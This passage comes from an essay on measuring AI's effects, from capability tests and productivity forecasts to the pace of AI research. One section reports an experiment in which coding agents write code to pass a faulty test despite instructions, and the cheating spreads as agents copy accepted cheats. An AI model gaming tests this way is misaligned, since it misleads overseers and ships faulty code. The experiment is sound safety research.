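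It makes practical sense to test such abilities in the model, because a developer may put the same model into hundreds of products and can't test every one before release. Cyber capability tests try to establish whether a model can find serious flaws in software. If it can, that matters for every product that uses it. It matters even more if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because users can then remove the filters around it.

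A test that finds an ability is firmer evidence than one that doesn't, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools or instructions. But finding an ability doesn't establish how much harm will follow, since an attacker needs other things too. Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal for early warning depends on testing what models can do, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

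### Agents that cheat in company

Few experiments have tested the same AI model both alone and as part of a larger system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 such preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to use special tricks to pass a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Writing code just to satisfy the faulty test counted as cheating.

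When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model into teams whose members could see one another's earlier programs, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating program had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Testing agents only on their own would have revealed almost none of this effect.

Part of the gap between 7% and 94% came from the instructions. Agents in teams also read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. A later experiment kept the sentence and changed only the number of accepted cheats that agents were shown. Showing one instead of none raised cheating from 44% to 96%. That increase is still very large, and it is a fairer measure of the effect of a teammate's example than the original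 gap.

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only the planted cheater's neighbours were exposed to cheating at random, though, so some of that gap may have other causes. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

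The effect also depends on the model. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't establish how often a first cheat would arise in real teams of agents.

Other agents could also make the system safer. When honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. An AI reviewer had a more mixed effect. It performed very well as a component, rejecting all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Whether that would matter in practice depends on whether the reviewer also stops the copies. If it does, the company loses time but ships no faulty code.

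### People who rely on an AI warning

People may also perform differently once they work with an AI system. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, using a method they call Joint Activity Testing, which measures people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They describe the study for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

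In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction of an emergency, with notes the AI had added to the patient's data, or with both. The researchers scored them on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that their ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that they worried more about patients who were not having an emergency than about those who were.

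The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and the nurses tended to follow its mistakes on those cases. Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would have suggested the opposite, because a hospital might reasonably have expected the nurses to correct the AI where they were stronger.

The researchers chose the cases to cover good and bad predictions, so the study doesn't measure how often such a tool would mislead nurses on a real ward. Most of the participants were students, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Suppose the tool misleads nurses in one case in twenty and helps in the rest, with effects in the middle of the ranges above. On average they would do about 52% better than without it. In the cases where it misled them, they would do about as badly as if they had rated the patients at random, or worse. The average gain could justify using the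 tool if those cases are minor, but not if they include the patients who most need help.

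## From firms to the whole economy

Restaurants, hospitals, shops and building sites employ far more people than software companies do, so a forecast for a whole economy has to weight each kind of work by its size. Economists usually do this with a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In the version they use for AI, an economy's productivity gain is roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the percentage saving on those tasks. If writing reports accounts for 2% of costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.2%.

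### Hulten's theorem

With many tasks, the gains add up:

$$\Delta \ln Y \;\approx\; \sum_i s_i\,\Delta \ln A_i$$

$Y$ is what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of costs, and $A_i$ is productivity on that task. The changes are in logarithms, so small ones are close to percentage changes.

Only a task's cost share and the size of the improvement matter here. In a well-functioning market, businesses already spend on each thing up to the point where another pound would do just as much good elsewhere. So as long as the savings are small, a pound saved on electricity is worth the same as a pound saved on advertising jingles, even though people could do without jingles more easily.

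The theorem also requires efficient markets. If a monopoly keeps an industry too small, an improvement that makes the industry grow can be worth more than its cost share suggests. The list of tasks must also stay the same. The formula leaves out new products, reorganised firms and faster scientific discovery, so a forecast based on it assumes their effects are zero.

A task that becomes five times as fast is not a small change. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between the affected tasks and all the others. If the affected tasks start with a share $s$ of costs and become $g$ times as productive, and people can move freely between tasks, output changes by a factor of

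$$\left[s\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-s)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1 it becomes $g^s$, which is Hulten's formula with constant cost shares. The table is for tasks that make up 11% of costs.

| σ | Gain in output if the tasks become 10% more productive | Gain if they become 5 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 19% |
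| 2 | 1.1% | 44% |

Hulten's shortcut is safe for the small improvement, where σ hardly matters. But for the large one, the same speedup on the same tasks could produce a gain of 10% or 44% depending on σ, which a trial of the tasks doesn't measure.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derived the general correction for large changes. It depends on how easily businesses can substitute one input for another, who supplies whom, and whether production gets cheaper with scale. Their best-known example is the oil shocks of the 1970s. In a 2017 working paper, the estimated damage is 0.7% of world GDP under the simple formula and 2.4% after allowing for the next level of detail. The correction in the published version is slightly smaller, almost tripling the estimate. The estimate rises because oil was hard to replace, so its share of costs grew as it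 became scarce.

The same mechanism works in reverse for improvements. When AI makes a task cheap and demand for it grows little, the task's share of costs shrinks, so the next improvement in it adds less to overall productivity. Spending shifts to whatever has not improved, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced cumulative US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

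### Three forecasts from one formula

Some forecasts are for labour productivity (output per hour worked) and others are for total factor productivity, or TFP (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Forecasters who start from labour savings multiply them by labour's share of costs to get the gain in TFP.

The best-known low forecast comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He started from an estimate that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI. As the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he combined this with an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of exposed tasks. That study was about computer vision, so its relevance to chatbots is doubtful. He took the saving on each task to be 27%, based on early trials in call centres and professional writing, and labour's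 share to be 0.57. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.7% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's own figure of at most 0.66%.

Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the trial with over 500 professionals, contains a much higher forecast. Participants with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, mainly because they finished tasks sooner. Merali assumed that better models would keep cutting task time by 8% a year and used the fifth year's gain, 1.813/0.92⁵ − 1, or 175%, to represent the decade. He kept Acemoglu's 19.9% and 0.57 but assumed that automating exposed tasks would always be profitable, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wages. His forecast is therefore 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%.

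The third forecast comes from a 2025 Anthropic research note by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The average saving was about 80%, which makes a task five times as fast. They matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of the national wage bill. METR condenses the calculation to 0.11 × ln 5, because people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of the wage bill. This comes to between 17% and 18%, or 1.8% a year if AI takes ten years to reach the whole economy.

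| | Acemoglu | Anthropic | *Scaling Laws* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 4.6% | 11% | 19.9% |
| Gain on those tasks | 27% | 161% (ln 5) | 175% |
| Labour's share | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 11% | 19.9% |

Merali's forecast is 28 times Acemoglu's. A factor of 3.0 comes from the larger gain in Merali's trial, 2.2 from the projected improvement in models, and 4.3 from assuming that automation is always profitable. The largest of these factors therefore doesn't depend on how much AI helps with a task. Anthropic's forecast is 16 times Acemoglu's, and most of that gap, a factor of 6, comes from a larger saving on each task.

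Other economists' estimates fall almost anywhere in between. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a framework like Acemoglu's in 2024 to estimate a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Researchers also have to choose how to define an affected task. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

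All three forecasts could be too low, because they leave out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but excludes these channels, which it considers the most important. Merali and Anthropic acknowledge the same omission in their own work. Anthropic also assumes that models never improve, and says its figure is not a prediction.

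### Fast requests within slow kinds of work

In its forecast, Anthropic assumes that a fivefold speedup on the requests people send to Claude applies to the whole O*NET task each request belongs to. METR thinks this is probably wrong. For example, one O*NET task for secretaries is preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Claude may well turn source material into a memo in a fifth of the time, but that is only part of the task.

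Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents: two turning notes into memos and eight agreeing the contents with colleagues. Claude makes the first task five times as fast and doesn't change the second, so the ten hours of work now take 8.4, a speedup of 1.19. Hulten's formula uses the logarithm of the speedup, which is 0.17 for the document work as a whole and 1.61 for the memos alone. Using the memo speedup for all ten hours would therefore overstate the gain about ninefold.

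The worker may also start writing many more memos because they are now quick. The hours spent on documents might then return to ten, and usage data would show a popular task with an enormous speedup. METR points out that if people shift enough towards the quick requests, any speedup on those requests, however large, can come with an arbitrarily small gain in value. Without this problem, METR would have expected Anthropic's method to give too low a figure, because O*NET lists the work people did before AI and so misses the benefit of choosing better work afterwards.

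Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses. People probably bring Claude the tasks it is best at, and Claude has no data on the time they spend checking or finishing the work after the conversation ends. The randomised trials that Anthropic cites found smaller savings, ranging from 56% to below zero. Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software jobs with known durations, their rank correlation with the true times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, given that Claude was given only a title and a description, but the test covers one occupation and only estimates of how long work takes without AI. No comparable data exist for the time savings.

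In January 2026, Anthropic revisited the question in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, in which Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues accounted for tasks that Claude fails to complete. According to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a summary by the software vendor Gend, this cut the forecast from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year. METR notes that Appel and colleagues also calculated upper and lower bounds for different elasticities of substitution, but still assumed the same speedup for everything within an O*NET task. The revision therefore addresses unreliable answers and bottlenecks, but not METR's objection.

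### Averages of trials

A forecaster who distrusts Claude's estimates can use trials instead. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, averaged the results of seven studies of customer service, writing, consulting and coding, six of them randomised. The mean gain was 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies, and they used 30% in their forecast.

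The 37% average mixes three different units. Customer-service agents in one study handled 15% more requests an hour, writers in another finished 40% sooner, and one of the coding studies reported a gain of 53% in logarithms. Finishing 40% sooner means producing 1/0.6 times as much per hour, a gain of 67%, and 53% in logarithms is a gain of 70%. Filippucci and colleagues also converted all seven results to output per hour:

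| Study | Kind of work | Gain as reported | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson et al. | Customer service | 15% more output | 15% |
| Cui et al. | Coding | 26% more output | 26% |
| Dell'Acqua et al. | Consulting | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Haslberger et al. | Emails and reading | 29% less time | 41% |
| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | 40% less time | 67% |
| Gambacorta et al. | Coding | 53% (in logarithms) | 70% |
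| Peng et al. | Coding | 56% less time | 126% |

They now put the mean at 57%, though the rounded figures in the table average 55%. The consulting result concerns quality, so it doesn't really belong in the last column.

Replacing 27% with 57% in Acemoglu's calculation raises the ten-year gain from 0.7% to 1.5%. That is still far below the other two forecasts, so differences over how to average these trials can't explain much of the disagreement. The trials also ran between 2020 and 2023, and few forecasters would expect their results to hold for current AI agents.

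The choice of unit matters far more when the gain is large. Merali's 175% is a rise in output per hour, equivalent to a 64% saving in time or a rise of 1.01 in the logarithm of output per hour. Putting these into Hulten's formula gives economy-wide gains of 19.9%, 7.2% and 11.5% respectively, whereas the three results would be about the same for a small improvement. Using the 175% directly gives the same answer as the exact formula with σ = 2, which assumes that businesses readily replace other kinds of work with work that AI makes cheaper.

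When AI makes office work more productive, some workers often move to jobs where productivity has barely changed, such as care or hairdressing. This shift looks like a drag on growth in standard growth accounts. Filippucci and colleagues correct the common misreading that the economy would therefore do better if these workers stayed in office work.

Suppose an economy of 100 workers needs one report for every haircut, and each report or haircut takes one worker a day. With 50 workers in each job, the economy produces 50 pairs a day. AI then doubles the output of report writers. If nobody can change jobs, there are 100 reports and 50 haircuts a day, so half the reports are useless. If 17 writers become hairdressers, the economy produces 66 pairs, about a third more. In this example, AI raises the number of pairs only if workers move into the job it didn't speed up.

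### Pay, hours and company accounts

Researchers can check task-based forecasts against records of what has happened to workers and firms. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) used Danish administrative data to study workers who started using chatbots. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), they found only small effects on earnings and hours, which suggests that gains on tasks do not lead one-for-one to labour-market changes.

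This is strong evidence about pay and hours but only indirect evidence about output. Most employees have fixed hours and a salary, so someone who finishes early does more work or has an easier afternoon, and neither changes that month's pay. If a chatbot saves 5% of a person's time and 5% of that saving reaches their pay (near the middle of the 3–7% range mentioned at the start), earnings rise by 0.25%. An effect that small would be very hard to detect even if the time saving were real.

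Company finances are closer to output. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. They then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get an "implied" productivity gain.

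| Average effect of AI on productivity | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| As implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

At least three-quarters of firms had no implied gain in 2025, so the 0.6% average came from a minority. Executives answered in ranges, which Baslandze and colleagues replaced with midpoints, so a gain of half a percent would probably count as zero, and one of 1% would count as 3%. They also tried the top and bottom of each range, and the gap between reported and implied gains remained.

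Both measures are still executives' opinions about what AI caused, and revenue is an imperfect measure of what an economy produces. Baslandze and colleagues found that implied gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers, and were not reliably linked to the aim of cutting labour costs. A better product could add to national output in a way that Hulten's formula misses. But if the extra customers came from a competitor, the national gain is smaller than the sum of the firms' gains.

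Baslandze and colleagues report similar results from a large international survey of managers by Yotzov and colleagues, from the same months. The managers reported small effects on productivity and employment so far and expected moderate ones in the future. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues, who measured firms' AI investment by their employees' skills and found that it raised growth, mainly through new products and mostly at larger firms. The study shows that firms can benefit from AI without any speedup on existing tasks. But the growth came largely from older kinds of AI, so the study can't establish how much firms gain from chatbots.

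### Output per hour in the United States

The most aggregated evidence is national output per hour, which rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. By Anthropic's figures, that equals the average annual growth in US labour productivity since 1947 and is slightly above the 1.8% average since 2019.

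Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to show AI's effect. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) releases with reports by Quartz (2026) and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Change in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 (first estimate) | +4.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (first estimate) | +2.8% |
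| First quarter of 2026 (revised) | +0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (first estimate) | +3.6% |

The bureau first estimated growth in early 2026 at 0.8%. A single revision lowered that estimate by half a percentage point, nearly as much as the whole effect that finance chiefs' answers implied for 2025.

Productivity growth looks better over a longer period. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that productivity grew 2.7% a year between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, well above its trend. This growth began soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some commentators credit AI. The timing is weak evidence for that, because productivity sped up before most firms had bought much AI. Even in 2025, the median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues spent only about $2,000 on it. Other factors also affect productivity. Marketplace's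 *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggested that weak hiring might be holding productivity back.

Economists could eventually use national figures to distinguish between some of the forecasts. A gain of 1.8% a year would double the recent growth rate, and economists would notice it within several years. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.07% a year, which is too small to detect in these data even after a decade. If productivity growth stays near 2%, that will be evidence against the high forecasts for the years they cover, but it will not confirm Acemoglu's.

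### Concluding that AI does not help

Some readers go further and conclude from unremarkable statistics that AI can't be helping people much with their work. This inference from the whole to its parts is the downward form of the mistake described in the first section. An economy's gain is the product of several factors, including the share of work on which people use AI, the gain each time they use it, and the fraction of that gain that remains after bottlenecks and competition. If the economy's gain is small, at least one factor must be small, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

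If AI halves the time for tasks that make up 10% of all work, but people use it for only a tenth of that work, output rises by about 0.5%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2% a year, which is too little to notice in the quarterly figures even though every user works twice as fast on those tasks. The statistics do rule out the claim that people throughout the economy already use AI for a fifth of all work, that it doubles their speed on that work, and that the whole gain reaches national output, because output would then have risen by more than 10%.

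Economists had the same argument about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", now known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and Baslandze and colleagues describe research that traced some of the increase to industries where firms had reorganised production around computers. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that computers didn't measure up to the great inventions of the past. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the Solow paradox had returned with AI.

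The comparison shows that a long delay is possible, but it can't show that one is happening now, because people remember the technologies that eventually raised productivity. The two episodes also differ in how firms pay for the technology. In the 1990s, about half the gain in output per worker came from giving workers more equipment. Baslandze and colleagues put that share at about 15% for AI today, because most firms rent it through subscriptions. Renting is quicker than building, which might shorten the delay, but buying a subscription doesn't reorganise a firm.

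### Slow adoption, the J-curve and missing output

The simplest explanation for a delay is that many firms have barely started. In the same survey, 59% of firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026. Of those that had not invested, 42% thought the technology was immature, and 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. Anthropic's forecast assumes AI reaches the entire economy, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when a typical firm has a few subscriptions.

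A second explanation applies to firms that have adopted AI seriously. Their staff spend time learning the tools, rewriting procedures and trying things that fail. Official statistics mostly count this investment as ordinary working time that produced nothing. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical firm normally produces 100 units a year. In the first year, its employees spend a tenth of their time reorganising, and AI makes them 5% more productive in the rest. Output is 0.9 × 105, or 94.5. In the second year, they return to production full-time, the new arrangement makes them 15% more productive than before AI, and output is 115. An official statistician would record a fall of 5.5% followed by a rise of 22%. The fall hides the 5% productivity gain in the first year, and the rise makes the whole improvement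 appear to happen in the second.

Baslandze and colleagues think a delay of this kind explains why executives report larger gains than their revenues imply. In all four sectors of their survey, the gains that executives reported for 2025 were close to the implied gains they expected for 2026, as would happen if faster work in 2025 led to higher sales in 2026. This pattern fits a J-curve, but it could also reflect optimism, since the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts.

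A third possibility is that some of the benefit never gets into the statistics. GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a medical letter, GDP doesn't change. If a consultant's report gets better but costs the same, GDP rises only if statisticians adjust for quality, which is hard for services. The professionals in Merali's trial produced work that graders rated 0.34 standard deviations higher, and an improvement like that could easily go unrecorded. But such gaps existed before AI, so they can explain low growth now only if AI has made them larger.

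Profits are an even poorer guide to how useful AI is. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is a financial bubble, notes that if customers get most of the gains, share prices may overstate how much AI suppliers will keep. Those prices could therefore collapse even if AI is very useful, and high prices don't prove that it is.

### Telling a late gain from an absent one

The claim that gains will come later is testable only if it specifies when and where they should appear. Otherwise, it can be used to excuse any disappointing figure. The finance chiefs' forecast is specific enough to test, since they expected implied gains to rise from 0.6% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. If a new survey of the same firms finds gains close to 1.8% for 2026, that would support the lag explanation. If it finds 0.6% again, with 1.8% now expected for 2027, the executives were probably too optimistic.

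Researchers would learn more by comparing firms by time since adoption than by calendar year. If firms are on a J-curve, those that adopted AI in 2023 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that adopted it in 2025, especially if they reorganised their work. If there are no gains, early adopters will not pull ahead however long researchers wait. Researchers would also need to check that early adopters had not simply taken customers from their competitors.

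Better models complicate this test. If productivity jumps in 2027, the cause may be 2027's models rather than a delayed benefit from 2024's. Comparing firms that use the same current model but began reorganising at different times would help to separate these two causes.

If AI is behind an acceleration in productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. Executives expect the largest gains from AI in finance and high-skill services, and smaller ones in manufacturing and construction. Newsroom America reports that in the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in manufacturing and 3.6% in nonfarm business as a whole. The difference is in the expected direction, but one quarter is far too little evidence to attribute it to AI, and manufacturing might have had a weak quarter for many other reasons.

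Data on how people use the time they save would also help. If they spend it checking AI output for mistakes, the gain on the task was smaller than it looked. If they spend it waiting for an approval, the gain could still arrive once the firm changes its procedures. If they go home earlier, they are already better off, but measured output per hour will rise only if their recorded hours fall.

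## From coding speed to the pace of AI research

AI developers employ too few people for their productivity to show in national statistics, but faster work there could matter more than faster work elsewhere because a better model may help researchers build the next one sooner. Forecasts that AI will soon advance by several years' worth in a single year depend heavily on this feedback loop. Most of the evidence, though, comes from programming and other self-contained tasks. Research also involves deciding what to try, running experiments on scarce computer chips and working out what the results mean.

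Even very strong test results would not have convinced most forecasters in one small survey that such an acceleration was likely. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that AI would progress at three times its earlier pace for some two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Assuming that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose only to 20.5% and 18%. Eighteen forecasts are thin evidence, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

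### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day, on average, as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa calculated what the figure would imply for research if each line of code were worth as much as before.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and, pessimistically, that AI doesn't help with anything else they do. In the simplest model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of

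$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} = 2.83$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that went on coding before AI. An uplift of 2.83 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

This model sets the elasticity of substitution σ between coding and other research work at 1, and nobody knows the true value. Kwa therefore also used the previous section's formula for large improvements, with $\beta$ as coding's share and $g$ as how many times as fast AI makes coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the increase in code is

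$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

The first three columns of results below are Kwa's, for eight times as much code. For comparison, the last column applies the previous section's formula directly to coding that is eight times as fast.

| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift from 8 times the code | Researcher uplift if coding is 8 times as fast |
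|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

The uplift barely changes with σ when code output is known, but it nearly triples across the table when only coding speed is known. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who code faster will move their time to that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to produce the same amount. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to less valuable work.

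The cancellation is this close only because 8 is near $e^2$, or about 7.4. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. With $M$ = 45, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2, so the newer figure is a much weaker guide to research uplift than the older one.

Kwa's result also depends on assuming that researchers spent half their time coding, which is roughly the median of the figures that people Kwa asked considered reasonable. If they spent 30% of their time coding, the uplift from eight times the code would be 1.87, and if they spent 70%, it would be 4.29. Anthropic could reduce both uncertainties by measuring how its researchers spent their time before AI and how they spend it now.

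### Code that is worth less

Kwa worries most that the new lines are less useful than the old ones, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first developer trial, the ten programmers who completed jobs both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa combined this with a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

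Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain most of the later growth. Longer code could still become a bigger problem if researchers no longer have time to read it.

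Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful, like METR's "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Someone who spends an hour getting AI to write code that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the code is worth an hour of other work. If they choose sensibly, it has at least a twenty-fifth of the value of 25 hours' work. But coding with AI is fun, so people may spend time on code that is worth less than the other work they could have done.

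Others at METR disagree with how much Kwa concludes from one number. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds a doubling of researcher output plausible, but suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long, with about half of it nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift, about 2.5, could be too low because it leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 becomes 3.22.

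Estimating the hours a code change would take, instead of counting its lines, avoids treating longer code as more work but still doesn't measure the change's value. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used AI models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted code change by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. No unaided engineer could do that much in a day, so AI was very probably helping. Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on time saved, much as METR did with estimates from its own staff's transcripts.

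### Researchers and computing power

Even if researchers get 2.83 times as much done, AI research as a whole may not go 2.83 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the speedup is roughly

$$(\text{increase in research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{increase in computing power})^{0.45}$$

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Rush's more sceptical figures would make it about 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

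Greenblatt again assumes an elasticity of 1, this time between labour and computing power, but here the effect of that assumption doesn't cancel out. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.55 times as fast, and even unlimited labour couldn't make it more than 2.2 times as fast. Computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which would multiply research effort by about 1.6 a year under Greenblatt's formula. But a speedup from buying more chips isn't an effect of AI on research.

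This distinction helps explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower than Kwa's. In April 2026, in documentation for its Mythos Preview model, the company said AI had sped up its overall pace by "well short of" a sustained doubling, with the gains mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. That is compatible with researchers getting more than twice as much done, but Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell how far the two estimates differ.

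### Task length and time horizons

Many forecasts of automated research start from a different measure, METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, which may be minutes.

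In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to roughly seven working weeks.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart of these horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But a 27-hour horizon does not mean AI can do three days of anybody's job. Suppose a project consists of five 27-hour pieces, and a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right on any attempt. It would get all five right on the first attempt only about 3% of the time. If a quick test catches every failure, the model can retry the failed pieces, and it needs ten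 attempts on average to finish all five. The same model could therefore be nearly useless or very useful, depending on how easily someone can check its work.

Much research is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. A model that can complete any well-specified experiment might still be bad at choosing which experiments to run.

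The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

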